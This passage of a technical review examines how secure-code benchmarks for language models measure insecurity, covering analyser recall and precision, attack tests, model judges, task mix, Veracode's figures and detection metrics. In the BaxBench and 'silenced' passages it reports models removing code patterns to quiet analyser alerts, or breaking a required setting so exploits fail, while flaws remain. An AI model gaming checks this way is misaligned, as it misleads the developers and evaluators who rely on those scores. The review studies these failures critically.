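SecurityEval is the dataset used in the Copilot experiment where CodeQL found far fewer flaws than manual inspection did. *SecurityEval Dataset* (Siddiq and Santos, 2022) describes its 130 Python prompts, which cover 75 CWEs. Each prompt is the beginning of a program that is easy to finish insecurely. One has a function named `getDBConnection` and a comment asking for a database connection, which can lead a model to write a password into the code. Siddiq and Santos gave the prompts to Copilot and to an open model, InCoder, and counted an alert only if its CWE number matched the weakness the prompt targets.

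| Samples judged insecure, out of 130 | CodeQL | Bandit | Manual inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot | 24 | 14 | 96 |
| InCoder | 20 | 12 | 88 |

CodeQL caught at most 24 of the 96 flaws in Copilot's code, and fewer if any of its 24 alerts were false. This is a poor result given that 36 of the prompts came from examples of bad code in CodeQL's own documentation. The matching rule may explain part of the shortfall, since an alert under a closely related CWE number didn't count.

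Copilot is slightly worse than InCoder in all three columns, and Siddiq and Santos suggest that analysers could still help to compare two techniques quickly. Such a comparison works only if the analyser misses about the same share of flaws in both sets of code.

Firouzi and Ghafari ran a larger check on 1,080 samples from GPT-4o, which had criticised and revised its own code before giving a final answer. Human reviewers found the targeted weakness in 39% of the samples. Semgrep flagged 40%, but its recall was only 0.54 and its precision 0.52. The totals were close because Semgrep missed roughly 200 insecure samples and wrongly flagged about as many secure ones. CodeQL flagged 20% of the samples, with a recall of 0.34 and a precision of 0.67. Counting only the samples that both tools flagged raised precision to 0.76 and lowered recall to 0.30.

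### The CyberSecEval detector

Some benchmarks come with their own analyser. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark from Meta, includes a detector with 189 rules for 50 CWEs in eight languages. Unlike many analysers, it can handle code fragments that don't parse. It looks for insecure practices, such as calling C's `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits. It doesn't try to determine whether an attacker could exploit them.

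The same detector builds the tests and scores the answers. It first searches open-source projects for insecure lines. In some tests, the model under test receives the ten lines before an insecure line and continues the code. In others, it receives an instruction that a language model wrote from the surrounding code. The detector then checks each answer for insecure practices. On average, it flagged 30% of the answers from seven models of the time.

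Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 answers per language by hand and found that the detector had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%, both much better than CodeQL's or Semgrep's. But every test starts from a line that the detector has already caught, so no test is built around a flaw outside its rules. Its recall on flaws in general is probably lower.

The detector's precision may not carry over to other samples either. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the detector, possibly with a later set of rules, on 142 model-written Python samples labelled by humans. Recall was 68% and precision was 53%, so nearly half the samples the detector flagged were secure.

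### Several analysers on the same code

Running several analysers can catch some of what one misses. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025), an earlier version of *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, ran CodeQL, Bandit and a third analyser, Bearer, on the same samples. For a Qwen model hardened with SafeCoder, 99% of samples were secure according to CodeQL, 75% according to Bandit and 65% according to Bearer.

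The three tools also disagree on how the hardening methods rank, which is a bigger problem than the different levels they report. On one set of tasks, Bearer rated code from DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral as less secure with PromSec than without it, while Bandit rated it as more secure. On another set, three of the four methods made Mistral's code less secure according to Bandit, but only one of them did according to Bearer. CodeQL gave nearly everything a score close to 100%, including the unhardened models, which leaves almost no room for a method to show an improvement.

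Dai and colleagues therefore count a sample as secure only if none of the three analysers flags it. To test the tools, they also checked a small random sample of code from Mistral with SVEN by hand. Their published counts cover 42 samples, 21 of them insecure. CodeQL caught 2 of the insecure samples, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9, so together they caught at most 14. Combining the tools also combines their false alarms, which in this sample were two from Bandit and six from Bearer.

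### Correcting for an imperfect analyser

If the analyser's error rates are known, it is possible to estimate the true share of insecure samples from the share it flags. Call the true share p, the flagged share q, the recall r and the false positive rate f. The analyser flags a share r of the insecure samples and a share f of the secure ones, so

```
q = p × r + (1 - p) × f
```

and solving for p gives

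```
p = (q - f) / (r - f)
```

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

For the CyberSecEval detector, q is 0.30 and r is 0.79. Bhatt and colleagues don't report f, but the detector's precision of 96% implies an f of about 0.02, if that precision holds when the detector flags 30% of answers. With a slightly more cautious f of 0.03, the formula gives 0.27 / 0.76, so an estimated 36% of the answers contained an insecure practice.

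The correction is very sensitive to r and f. Suppose f was 0.45, as it was for this detector on Xu and colleagues' 142 samples. The detector would then flag 45% of the answers even if all of them were secure, so a flagged share of 30% would be impossible and the formula would return a negative number. The formula is also unreliable when r and f are nearly equal. On a set of 800 samples, half of them insecure, Xu and colleagues found that CodeQL flagged 37.5% of the insecure samples and 37% of the secure ones. With rates this close, the flagged share would be almost the same however many of the samples were insecure.

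Comparisons between models can also mislead, because r depends on the type of flaw and models differ in the flaws they produce. Suppose 40% of the samples from each of two models are insecure. The analyser's rules cover most of model A's flaws but less than half of model B's, so r is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. With f at 0.03 for both, the analyser flags 34% of A's samples and 18% of B's. A researcher who corrects both figures with the average recall of 0.6 gets 54% for A and 26% for B. The models are equally insecure, but the correction has widened the apparent gap from 16 points to 28.

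One could measure r separately for each CWE and each model, but this takes a lot of labelled code. SecurityEval, for instance, has fewer than two prompts per CWE on average. Labelling that much code by hand would also reduce the need for the analyser.

### Tests that run an attack

A security test avoids much of this uncertainty because it runs the code. Santos de Moura and colleagues point out that a sample fails CWEval's security test only if it behaves insecurely under the attack input, regardless of how the code looks. A failed test is strong evidence of a flaw because a known input produced a bad result.

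Passing a security test shows that one attack, or a few, did not work. For example, a program that should serve files only from a single folder might be tested with a request for `../secret.txt`, where `../` means "go up one folder". A program that deletes `../` from the request will pass. But if an attacker requests `....//secret.txt`, deleting the `../` in the middle leaves `../secret.txt`, and the attack succeeds. The test also doesn't detect other weaknesses, such as a missing password check. Santos de Moura and colleagues define "secure" as passing a set of targeted tests. This is a fair description of what they measured, but it is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word.

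Tests can catch many weaknesses that static analysers miss. Lunghi and colleagues looked at programs that passed the functional tests but failed the security tests for SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks. Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of these programs, because many of the weaknesses have no pattern in the code that a rule could match.

An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to security. In BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write complete web backends, every backend must use the address 0.0.0.0, because otherwise the tests couldn't connect to it. Semgrep raises an alert about that address. When Lunghi and colleagues gave the models these alerts, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt gave priority to the task. The tests could no longer reach the server, so the exploits failed and the code appeared safer. Requiring the functional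 tests to pass as well prevents this error, because an unreachable server fails those too.

Khan's automated scanner had a similar problem. It generated thousands of requests from each backend's description of itself and sent them to the running program. In one of the five tasks, a user-permissions system, the models wrote backends where only an administrator could create users, and no administrator existed. The scanner could not log in, so it tested none of the functions that require a login.

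Tests can also judge a secure program insecure, for example when it rejects an attack with a different error message from the one the test expects. In Khan's results, 24 of the scanner's 161 findings were cases where a backend refused a request that its own description allowed. This is a bug, but it is hard to see how an attacker would gain from it.

### Model judges

A model judge needs neither a rule for the flaw nor a running program, and it can take into account what the code is for. The simplest approach is to show a general-purpose model some code and ask whether it is vulnerable. Dai and colleagues tried this on their 42 hand-checked samples. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 20 of the 21 insecure samples but also 18 of the 21 secure ones. Llama 3.3 70B flagged all 42, so it had perfect recall but didn't distinguish secure code from insecure code. In one case Qwen flagged a program for leaking sensitive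 information through its logs, although the program didn't log anything.

The judges' false positive rates, as usually defined, are 86% for Qwen and 100% for Llama. Dai and colleagues give a rate of nearly 50%, but that is roughly the share of the judges' reports that were wrong.

Newer models also tend to flag secure code as insecure. On Xu and colleagues' 800 samples, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught between 88% and 91% of the insecure code but also flagged between 62% and 76% of the secure code. A benchmark that relied on their judgments would make almost every model appear to write insecure code.

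A judge trained for the job can do much better. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to classify code as safe or unsafe. It was right on 95.5% of the 800 samples, which came from the same dataset as its training examples. On the 142 human-labelled samples of generated code its accuracy fell to 83.8%, still well ahead of the analysers:

| 142 samples of generated Python | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
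| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQL | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| CyberSecEval detector | 68% | 53% | 45% |
| Trained judge | 78% | 83% | 12% |

The 83.8% figure is the relevant one for a benchmark, since a benchmark scores generated code. However, Xu and colleagues cross-checked the human labels with three other language models, so the labels were not fully independent of models.

They then used the judge to score their own method, BRACE, in which one model names the weaknesses that a task might lead to and a second model writes the code with official advice about those weaknesses in its prompt. The judge flagged between 0% and 9% of BRACE's Python samples, depending on the model that wrote them. But the judge had wrongly flagged 12% of the secure code in the 142-sample check, and at that rate it should flag about 12% of BRACE's samples even if all of them are secure. Chance could explain some of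 the discrepancy, since the check included only 82 secure samples. The advice may also lead models to write in a style that the judge is more likely to classify as secure. In either case, the error rates from the check can't be used to correct BRACE's score.

Xu and colleagues also evaluated BRACE on CWEval, which tests code by running attacks on it. With BRACE, 76% of tasks had at least one secure sample out of ten, compared with 66% with a plain request for secure code. In the evaluation that used the judge, which covered different tasks and a partly different set of models, an average of 91% of samples were rated safe with BRACE and 34% with the plain request. The two results aren't directly comparable, but BRACE did better in both, and its advantage was far smaller when the code was tested with attacks.

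### Human review and penetration testing

The error rates above all depend on the human labels being correct. Usually, a reviewer reads each sample and looks for the weakness that the task targets. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, one reviewer examined all 1,080 samples and a second independently examined 108 of them, one per task. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Such high agreement shows that the reviewers applied the same standard, but both could still have missed the same subtle flaw, and neither looked for other weaknesses.

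Some labels are also debatable. Dai and colleagues' main example of a flaw that CodeQL missed is a program that runs a shell script without checking it for malicious commands. The task was to run a script that the user provides, so whether this is a vulnerability depends on who is allowed to supply the script, which the task description doesn't specify.

In penetration testing, people attack the running program and adapt to what they find. Khan did this for 30 of the 75 backends and found flaws in 22 of them, including some in which the analysers and the scanner had found nothing. In several backends for the permissions task, anyone who registered could choose their own role, including administrator. The automated tools didn't flag these requests because their format was valid. Another backend read each incoming message in full before checking who had sent it, so a 500-megabyte message from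 someone who hadn't logged in crashed it. A payment backend checked whether an order was already paid but didn't lock the record, so simultaneous requests charged the customer more than once.

Finding such flaws requires some idea of what the program should forbid, so people are still better at it than rules. But manual testing is slow, and its results depend on the tester's skill and patience. Khan chose the three best and three worst backends for each task based on the automated results, so the 73% with confirmed flaws is not an estimate for all 75 backends. The eight backends in which testing found no flaws may still have some.

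### Scoring code with the tool that shaped it

Many methods for producing safer code use an analyser while generating it. PromSec, for example, keeps revising until Bandit reports no issues. If the same analyser then scores the result, the score partly measures how well the method avoids that analyser's warnings.

Lunghi and colleagues measured this effect by comparing analyser-guided methods with unguided models on RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag the solutions. In the two methods they developed themselves, an analyser checks the code after each new line. If it raises an alert, the method discards the flagged code and gives the model the alert before it continues. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. An independent model judge, which they had validated against human labels, confirmed a significant gain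 in security in only 2 of them.

The judge also makes mistakes and may have missed some smaller gains. But a model can also remove the pattern that triggers an alert and leave the flaw in place, which Lunghi and colleagues call "silenced". When this happens, guidance lowers r in the correction formula. Suppose that 40% of the code is insecure both before and after guidance, f is 0.03, and r falls from 0.6 to 0.2 because the remaining flaws no longer match the rules. The flagged share then drops from 26% to 10%, although the code is no more secure.

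The same problem should arise when developers train a model on an analyser's results, and it could be worse, since training gives the model many more chances to learn what the analyser misses. Lunghi and colleagues didn't train any of the models that wrote the code, so their result doesn't show how large the effect would be. Scoring with a different analyser helps only as far as its rules differ, and two analysers may check for the same patterns. Attack tests and human reviewers are safer if they had no part in producing the code.

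## How the choice of tasks and prompts moves the rate

Even with a perfect oracle, a secure code rate would depend on which tasks the researchers chose and how they worded them, because the rate is an average over those tasks. A good example is the series that Veracode, which sells code scanners, has published since July 2025, in which the tasks have stayed the same while the models have changed.

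### Eighty tasks and four weaknesses

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) describes a test of 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses. The weaknesses are log injection, cross-site scripting, the use of weak cryptographic algorithms, and SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command.

Each task is a function with some lines missing and a comment that describes what they should do. In one example, a Python function connects to a database, and the comment asks for the row of the `users` table that matches a given ID. The model can paste the ID into the query text, which allows SQL injection, or pass it separately in a prepared statement, which prevents it. The prompt never mentions security. Veracode's own analyser then checks whether the finished function contains the weakness the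 task targets.

Veracode checks that the code compiles but not that it works. It inspected a small subset by hand and concluded that code which is secure only because it is broken is extremely rare.

According to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models passed 87% of the cryptography tasks and 83% of the SQL injection tasks, but only 15% of the cross-site scripting tasks and 12% of the log injection tasks. No category is anywhere near the average, so the total depends mostly on how many tasks of each kind the test contains:

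| Mix of tasks | Cryptography | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting | Log injection | Total passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| Mostly the first two | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 71% |
| Mostly the last two | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 28% |
| No log injection | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 62% |

The models and their code are the same in every row. The choice of programming language has a similar effect. In Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), the pass rates were 62% for Python, 58% for C#, 57% for JavaScript and 29% for Java. Leaving out Java would raise the average of these rates from 51.5% to 59%.

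The mix of tasks can also change which model ranks first. Suppose model A passes 95% of the cryptography and SQL tasks and 10% of the others, while model B passes 80% and 30%. B scores higher overall when the two groups have equal shares (55% to 52.5%), but A scores higher with the mix in the second row of the table (78% to 70%).

No set of weights for combining the weaknesses into a total rate is neutral. The simplest choice, equal weights, doesn't match real work, because nobody writes equal amounts of code that logs messages and code that encrypts data. Weights could instead reflect how often real projects need the kind of code where each weakness can occur, or how much harm the weakness does. A team that builds web pages would want different weights from a team that maintains a database. The rates for individual weaknesses are more useful than the total because readers can apply their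 own weights.

A benchmark's rate doesn't reflect weaknesses that none of its tasks test for. Veracode chose four weaknesses that its analyser detects accurately and that a model can avoid without knowing anything about the rest of the application. It left out path manipulation, for example, because preventing it depends on which files the application is meant to serve. These criteria are sensible for an automatic test, but they also exclude the missing permission checks that Khan found by attacking web backends by hand.

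The four tasks also differ somewhat in what they require. A prepared statement is the right choice wherever the ID comes from. Escaping is harder to get right because, as Veracode explains, the model has to work out which variables hold data from outside, and a single function may not show this. The 12% for log injection may therefore partly reflect information missing from the task. The task is still fair, since a cautious programmer could strip line breaks from every message, but it tests whether a model is careful by default more than whether it can trace data through a program.

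### The rise from 56% to 62%

On 29 October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced the "first meaningful gain" since 2025, with an average pass rate of 62%. The July average was 56%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, went through the figures in Veracode's post and found two problems. The July average covered 11 models and the October average 18, so part of the rise may come from the change of models. And the breakdowns don't match the total:

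| October 2026 | Pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| Average of the 18 models' scores | 62.1% |
| Average of the four languages | 52.9% |
| Average of the four weaknesses | 50.4% |

With 20 tasks per weakness and 20 per language, all three should be about equal. According to Vonk, only the cross-site scripting category changed noticeably, from 15% to 18%. A three-point rise in one of four categories adds less than one point to the total, not six.

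The most likely explanation is that the total and the breakdowns cover different sets of models. The July figures also support this. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports averages of 51% for coding models and 52% for general-purpose ones, which cannot combine to give an overall average of 56%. Veracode describes the 56% as an average over more than 100 models, but Underhill (2026), in *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, gives enough scores for the 11 newest models to show that their average is between 54% and 57%. The 56% therefore seems to be the average for the new models, while the breakdowns seem to cover every model tested so far.

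If each breakdown averages all the models tested to date, the breakdowns hide most of the recent change. Suppose the July breakdown covered 150 models, roughly the number Veracode had tested by the spring, and the October one added 18. To lift the whole group's average on cross-site scripting from 15% to 18%, the 18 new models would need to pass about 43% of those tasks. The same calculation gives them about 91% on cryptography, 90% on SQL injection and 18% on log injection. These four rates average 60%, close to the 62% that Veracode reported.

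This is a reconstruction from rounded figures, and rounding alone could shift each of the four by several points. It also can't explain why the four weaknesses averaged 48% in the first edition when the total was 55%, since there were no earlier models to pool. But it suggests that new models have improved at avoiding cross-site scripting by far more than the three points in the published breakdown.

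Following one line of models avoids the problem of a changing group. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49% in October 2025, Opus 4.8 scored 62% in July 2026, and Opus 5.5 scored 73% in October 2026. That gain, about 19 tasks out of 80, is too large to be due to chance. Vonk reports that the weakest models in October scored between 44% and 50%, whereas the weakest in July scored 50%. The best models have improved much more than the average, which rose six points.

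The "record" of 73%, which Opus 5.5 shares with GPT-6-Sol, is less impressive. Veracode compared it with a previous high of 68%, but its July infographic, *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), gives 72% for the previous year's leader, GPT-5 Mini. Passing 58 tasks out of 80 is 72.5%, so the old and new records could be the same result, rounded differently.

Veracode has a commercial interest in these numbers. Vonk notes that the October post recommends a mid-priced model with Veracode's scanner over a top model without one. The company also chose the tasks and owns the analyser that scores them. This doesn't make the results wrong, and a firm that only wanted to alarm its customers would probably not have announced a gain. But it is a good reason to want the task-level results, which would quickly settle the question of the averages.

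### How precise a score on 80 tasks can be

Eighty tasks are a small sample of all the code that people might ask for. If the tasks are independent draws from some larger pool, the usual 95% margin of error for a pass rate p on n tasks is

```
margin = 1.96 × sqrt( p × (1 - p) / n )
```

For p = 0.62 and n = 80, this gives 0.106, or about 11 percentage points either way. A model that scores 62% could plausibly have a true rate from 51% to 73%, which covers much of Veracode's October table.

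The formula's assumptions are only roughly true, so the real margin may be smaller or larger than it gives. If we care only about these four weaknesses, weighted equally, part of the variation disappears because every model faces exactly 20 tasks of each kind. With the July category rates, the margin shrinks to about 8 points. But the five tasks for, say, log injection in Java are variations on one theme, so a model will tend to pass or fail them together. If the correlation within each group of five is 0.5, the 80 tasks carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the basic margin grows to 18 points. The test also samples only four weaknesses out of hundreds, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know about security in general.

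Comparisons between models are more precise than this suggests, provided that both models attempt the same tasks. Suppose A passes 58 tasks and B passes 50, a difference of 10 points. If each model had its own random set of 80 tasks, the margin on the difference would be about 14 points, so the result could easily be luck. But with shared tasks, a hard task lowers both scores and cancels out. Only the tasks on which the models disagree matter. If A alone passes 10 tasks and B alone passes 2, the margin is

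```
1.96 × sqrt( (10 + 2) - (10 - 2)² / 80 ) / 80  =  0.082
```

That is about 8 points, so the 10-point difference is probably real. If the models had disagreed on 40 tasks, with 24 for A and 16 for B, the margin would be about 15 points. Readers can do this calculation only if the benchmark publishes its results task by task, because total scores don't include the number of disagreements.

Averaging over 18 models doesn't remove the uncertainty about the tasks, because all 18 attempt the same 80. If those tasks are unusually hard, every score is too low, and so is the average.

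A cheaper way to collect more data is to draw more answers to each task. This helps less than one might expect. The uncertainty has two parts, the variation between tasks and the variation between answers to the same task, and extra answers reduce only the second. Models are often consistent, since one that pastes an ID into a query usually does so every time. Suppose three quarters of the variation is between tasks:

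| Design | Answers in total | Margin at a 62% pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 tasks, 1 answer each | 80 | 10.6 points |
| 80 tasks, 10 answers each | 800 | 9.4 points |
| 80 tasks, 100 answers each | 8,000 | 9.2 points |
| 320 tasks, 1 answer each | 320 | 5.3 points |

Using four times as many tasks halves the margin of error, while drawing a hundred times as many answers per task barely changes it. Santos de Moura and colleagues drew 100 answers for each of CWEval's 119 tasks, so their estimates of how the models behave are very precise for those tasks but much less precise for other tasks. The extra answers are still needed for measures such as func-sec@50.

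### Functions, backends and repositories

People now ask models to do much more than fill in a few lines. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked models to write whole web backends, the server side of web applications. They combined 28 scenarios with 14 software frameworks in six languages to get 392 tasks. The model receives a formal specification of the requests the backend must handle, along with a description in words.

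Security experts wrote exploits for each scenario, and these run automatically against the finished backend. According to *BaxBench*'s website, some send malicious requests to the backend, while others search the files it produced for problems such as unencrypted secrets. The same functional tests and exploits work for every framework because they depend only on what the backend does.

The best model's joint pass rate was 38%, so the other 62% of its backends were broken or exploitable. On average, about half of the backends that worked were insecure. These results are for models from early 2025 and are a poor guide to how current models would score.

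The 392 tasks are also not fully independent, because they repeat 28 scenarios in different frameworks. If a model's success depended only on the scenario, there would effectively be 28 tasks. The margin of error on a 38% score would be about 5 points with 392 independent tasks and 18 points with 28, so the actual margin is somewhere in between.

Larger tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a backend has ten parts and each has an independent 90% chance of being secure, the whole backend has only about a 35% chance. A model's score would therefore fall as tasks got bigger even if each part were just as likely to be secure, so the drop isn't evidence that the model writes worse code in larger programs. The 35% figure is still the right one for someone who has to put the whole backend online.

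Program size alone doesn't explain the rates. The programs in DualGauge are much smaller than a backend, yet GPT-5's joint rate on them in Python was only 14.8%, well below the 38% that an older model reached on BaxBench. The strictness of the tests and the detail in the specification seem to matter at least as much as size. Isolating the effect of size requires tasks that pose the same scenario at several sizes, as those in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* do.

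Most professional coding takes place in an existing repository, which holds a project's files and history. The surrounding code can help a model by showing where data comes from or supplying a safe function to call, but it can also do harm if it is insecure and the model copies its style. Veracode deliberately left this context out because it expected that a model would tend to write queries the way the surrounding code does. It also tested models without the tools, instructions and review steps that a coding agent adds.

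Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, describes a July 2026 study in which Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 200 tasks. Some tasks came from CyberSecEval, Meta's set of short code fragments, and the others came from SusVibes, a benchmark that puts the model inside an open-source project where a real vulnerability once occurred. Checkmarx, which sells application security products, paid for the study but says it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions.

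The models produced working code in 83% to 95% of tasks, but code that both worked and avoided the targeted flaw in only 24% to 36%. Lagonsin writes that two thirds to three quarters of the working answers were insecure. That is close to the 64% to 76% of all answers that failed the joint test, whereas the published ranges imply only that between 57% and 75% of working answers were insecure. The account doesn't give separate joint rates for the two benchmarks, so we can't tell whether the models did better or worse in a real repository than on a fragment.

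On the same 200 tasks, the joint rate, meaning the share of code that both worked and was secure, ranged from 24% to 36% across models. On Veracode's tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 68% and Opus 4.8 passed 62%. The tests took place in the same month and included some of the same models. However, SusVibes and CyberSecEval both start from places where programmers are known to have written insecure code, which is a harder selection than Veracode's, and the joint rate also counts broken code as a failure.

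### What the prompt asks for

Veracode doesn't mention security in its prompts because programmers often don't realise that a request has security implications, and because there are endless ways to word a security reminder, each of which might produce a different result. Both reasons are fair, but many developers do ask for secure code, and coding products often add hidden instructions of their own, so it matters how much a reminder helps.

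BaxBench tests how the prompt affects security by using three versions of each prompt. The first only describes the task. The second adds a general reminder to follow good security practice. The third names the specific weaknesses that could arise in that task. BaxBench calls this third version unrealistic, since a developer would have to foresee every pitfall, and treats it as an upper bound. The comparison is still informative, because a model that writes secure code only when the prompt names the flaw is evidently able to implement the defence but omits it by default.

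The BaxBench team found that security requirements make the code more complicated and that models then get more of the ordinary behaviour wrong. A request for secure code also slightly lowered Llama 3.1 70B's joint rate at one attempt on Peng and colleagues' small functions.

In Kabanov's study, a reminder to follow best practice improved results on the repository tasks by 1 to 8 percentage points. At the lower end, that is a task or two at most, and chance could account for it. More structured methods did much better:

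| Method | Secure and working |
| --- | --- |
| Plain request | 24–36% |
| List the likely threats, then write the code | 43–49% |
| List the threats, write the code, then review its security | 47–56% |

The extra steps use four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. With the same computing, a developer could generate four or five answers without those steps, but would then have to pick out a secure one. The review step at least produces a single answer to use.

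Some models named the right defence in their list of threats but still wrote vulnerable code. Kabanov concludes that the main problem is implementing the defence rather than knowing about it. Even with the most expensive method, nearly half of the tasks ended without code that was both secure and working.

The evidence on reasoning, where a model works through a problem before it answers, is mixed. When Kabanov told the models to reason harder, security didn't improve and the number of working solutions halved. The test set-up may explain that drop, since a limit on running time or output length could cause one that large. Veracode, by contrast, found that reasoning models averaged 56% and other models 51%. In its October 2025 results, GPT-5 scored 70% and the non-reasoning version, GPT-5-chat, scored 52%. But OpenAI may also have trained the two models differently, so the gap can't be attributed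 to reasoning alone. Changing the reasoning setting on one model isolates the effect of reasoning, at least for that model and those tasks.

Vague requests can make generated code less secure. Wang and colleagues wrote Python tasks at four levels of quality, judged by how clear, complete and consistent the request was, and models produced insecure code more often as the quality fell. Unlike the inverted advice used by Tessa and colleagues, these requests were not meant to trick the models.

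Benchmark prompts are usually clear and complete, so published rates may not match what developers get. Code may be less secure than in the benchmark when a developer types one hurried sentence, and more secure when a coding agent lists threats and reviews its own work.

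## Recall, precision and F1 for finding vulnerabilities

Most papers on finding vulnerabilities combine precision (P) and recall (R) in a single score, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

```
F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
```

The detector in the earlier example, which examines 20 vulnerable and 80 clean functions, has a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one. With a precision of 10% and a recall of 100%, F1 is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55.

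### What F1 leaves out

F1 doesn't depend on true negatives. If the same detector had correctly cleared 7,000 clean functions instead of 70 and still raised ten false alarms, its false positive rate would fall from 12.5% to 0.14%, but its F1 would still be 0.67.

Recall, precision and F1 leave out true negatives because, when flaws are rare, counting them can inflate a model's score, as happens with accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives the example of 100 pieces of code, one of them vulnerable. A model that calls everything secure is 99% accurate, but it misses the only vulnerability, so its F1 is 0.

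F1 weights misses and false alarms equally, although a missed flaw may let an attacker in and a false alarm only wastes a reviewer's time.

A bigger problem is that a detector that flags everything can have a high F1. On a balanced test set, half vulnerable and half clean, it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. *AEGIS* (2026) points out that such a detector is useless in practice because its false positive rate is 100%. In *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*, Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues (2026) ran 22 open models through several published detection systems, and two small Llama models reached an F1 of 0.67 with one called GRACE by answering "vulnerable" almost every time.

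The score for flagging everything depends on the share of the test set that is vulnerable. If that share is v, precision is v, recall is 1, and F1 is 2v / (1 + v):

| Vulnerable share of the test set | F1 for flagging everything |
| --- | --- |
| 2.7% (PrimeVul's full test set) | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

An F1 of 0.67 is a reasonable result when a fifth of the functions are vulnerable, but when half of them are, a tool can get the same score by flagging every function.

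The last row applies to *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, where precision is always 1.0 because every function tested is vulnerable. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 440 of 451 functions when it saw only their code, for an F1 of 0.988, but a program that labels every function vulnerable would score 1.0.

The design also weakens the study's main comparison. When GPT-4.1 Mini saw the functions that the target function calls, the share it flagged fell from 74% to 54%. The paper concludes that the extra context made detection worse. But the context may have made the model less likely to flag code in general, which might also have reduced false alarms on clean code. The study can't check this because it included no clean code.

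### F-beta and the Matthews coefficient

F-beta is a version of F1 that lets researchers choose how much recall matters relative to precision:

```
F-beta = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)
```

With β = 1, the Fβ score is F1. With β = 2 it favours recall, which suits a first screening whose reports a later step can check with little effort. With β = 0.5 it favours precision, which suits a tool that interrupts a developer with every alert.

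The choice between F1 and F2, which gives recall more weight, can change which detector looks better. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) argues for models specialised in security. Its specialised model has an F1 of 0.873 and a false positive rate of 9.7%, and its precision of 0.904 implies a recall of about 84%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a recall of 92% but wrongly flags 43% of the clean functions. The published figures imply that about half the functions were vulnerable, which would give Sonnet an F1 of about 0.79, well below the specialised model's 0.873. But F2 is about 0.86 for both. Someone who is able to check many false alarms would have little reason to prefer the specialised model.

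F2 makes the trivial strategy look even better, though. Flagging everything on a balanced set gives an F2 of 0.83.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this problem because it uses all four cells of the table:

```
MCC = (TP × TN - FP × FN) / sqrt((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))
```

MCC runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the verdicts have no relation to the labels. If a detector gives every item the same verdict, the formula becomes 0/0, which researchers count as 0 by convention. For the detector with 15 true positives and 10 false positives, MCC is 1,000 / 1,732, or 0.58.

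MCC helps check whether a system with a good F1 can distinguish vulnerable code from clean code or just flags most code as vulnerable. Wang (2026), in *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection*, tested a system in which three model agents examine the code and a fourth checks their reports. On 132 vulnerable and 130 clean functions, it had a recall of 100%, a precision of 62.9% and an F1 of 77.2%. Those figures imply 78 false alarms, which is 60% of the clean functions, and an MCC of about 0.50. Flagging every function without any analysis would have given an F1 of 67%, only ten points lower.

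MCC doesn't reflect how serious different mistakes are either, so it can't replace F-beta for a team that knows how serious each kind is. It also needs a count of true negatives, which some tests don't provide.

### What counts as one finding

The same output can give very different recall figures, depending on what the researchers count. Suppose a file has three vulnerable lines in two functions, and a detector reports one of those lines. Recall is 1 out of 1 if the researchers count files, 1 out of 2 if they count functions, and 1 out of 3 if they count lines. Counting larger units produces higher scores, but the reports are less useful.

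When a detector classifies functions or files, researchers can count the clean ones and calculate a false positive rate and MCC. Tests in which it reports on locations or a whole project usually give only recall, precision and F1, because there is no natural way to count the places where it was right to report nothing.

Scoring locations also requires a rule for matching a report to a known flaw. Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026), in *CyberLLM*, planted 47 flaws in nine files of automotive software. They count a flaw as found if a report points to within three lines of it. Each report can match only one flaw, and each flaw only one report. The report doesn't have to name the right CWE, so a detector can get credit for reporting a different problem on a nearby line.

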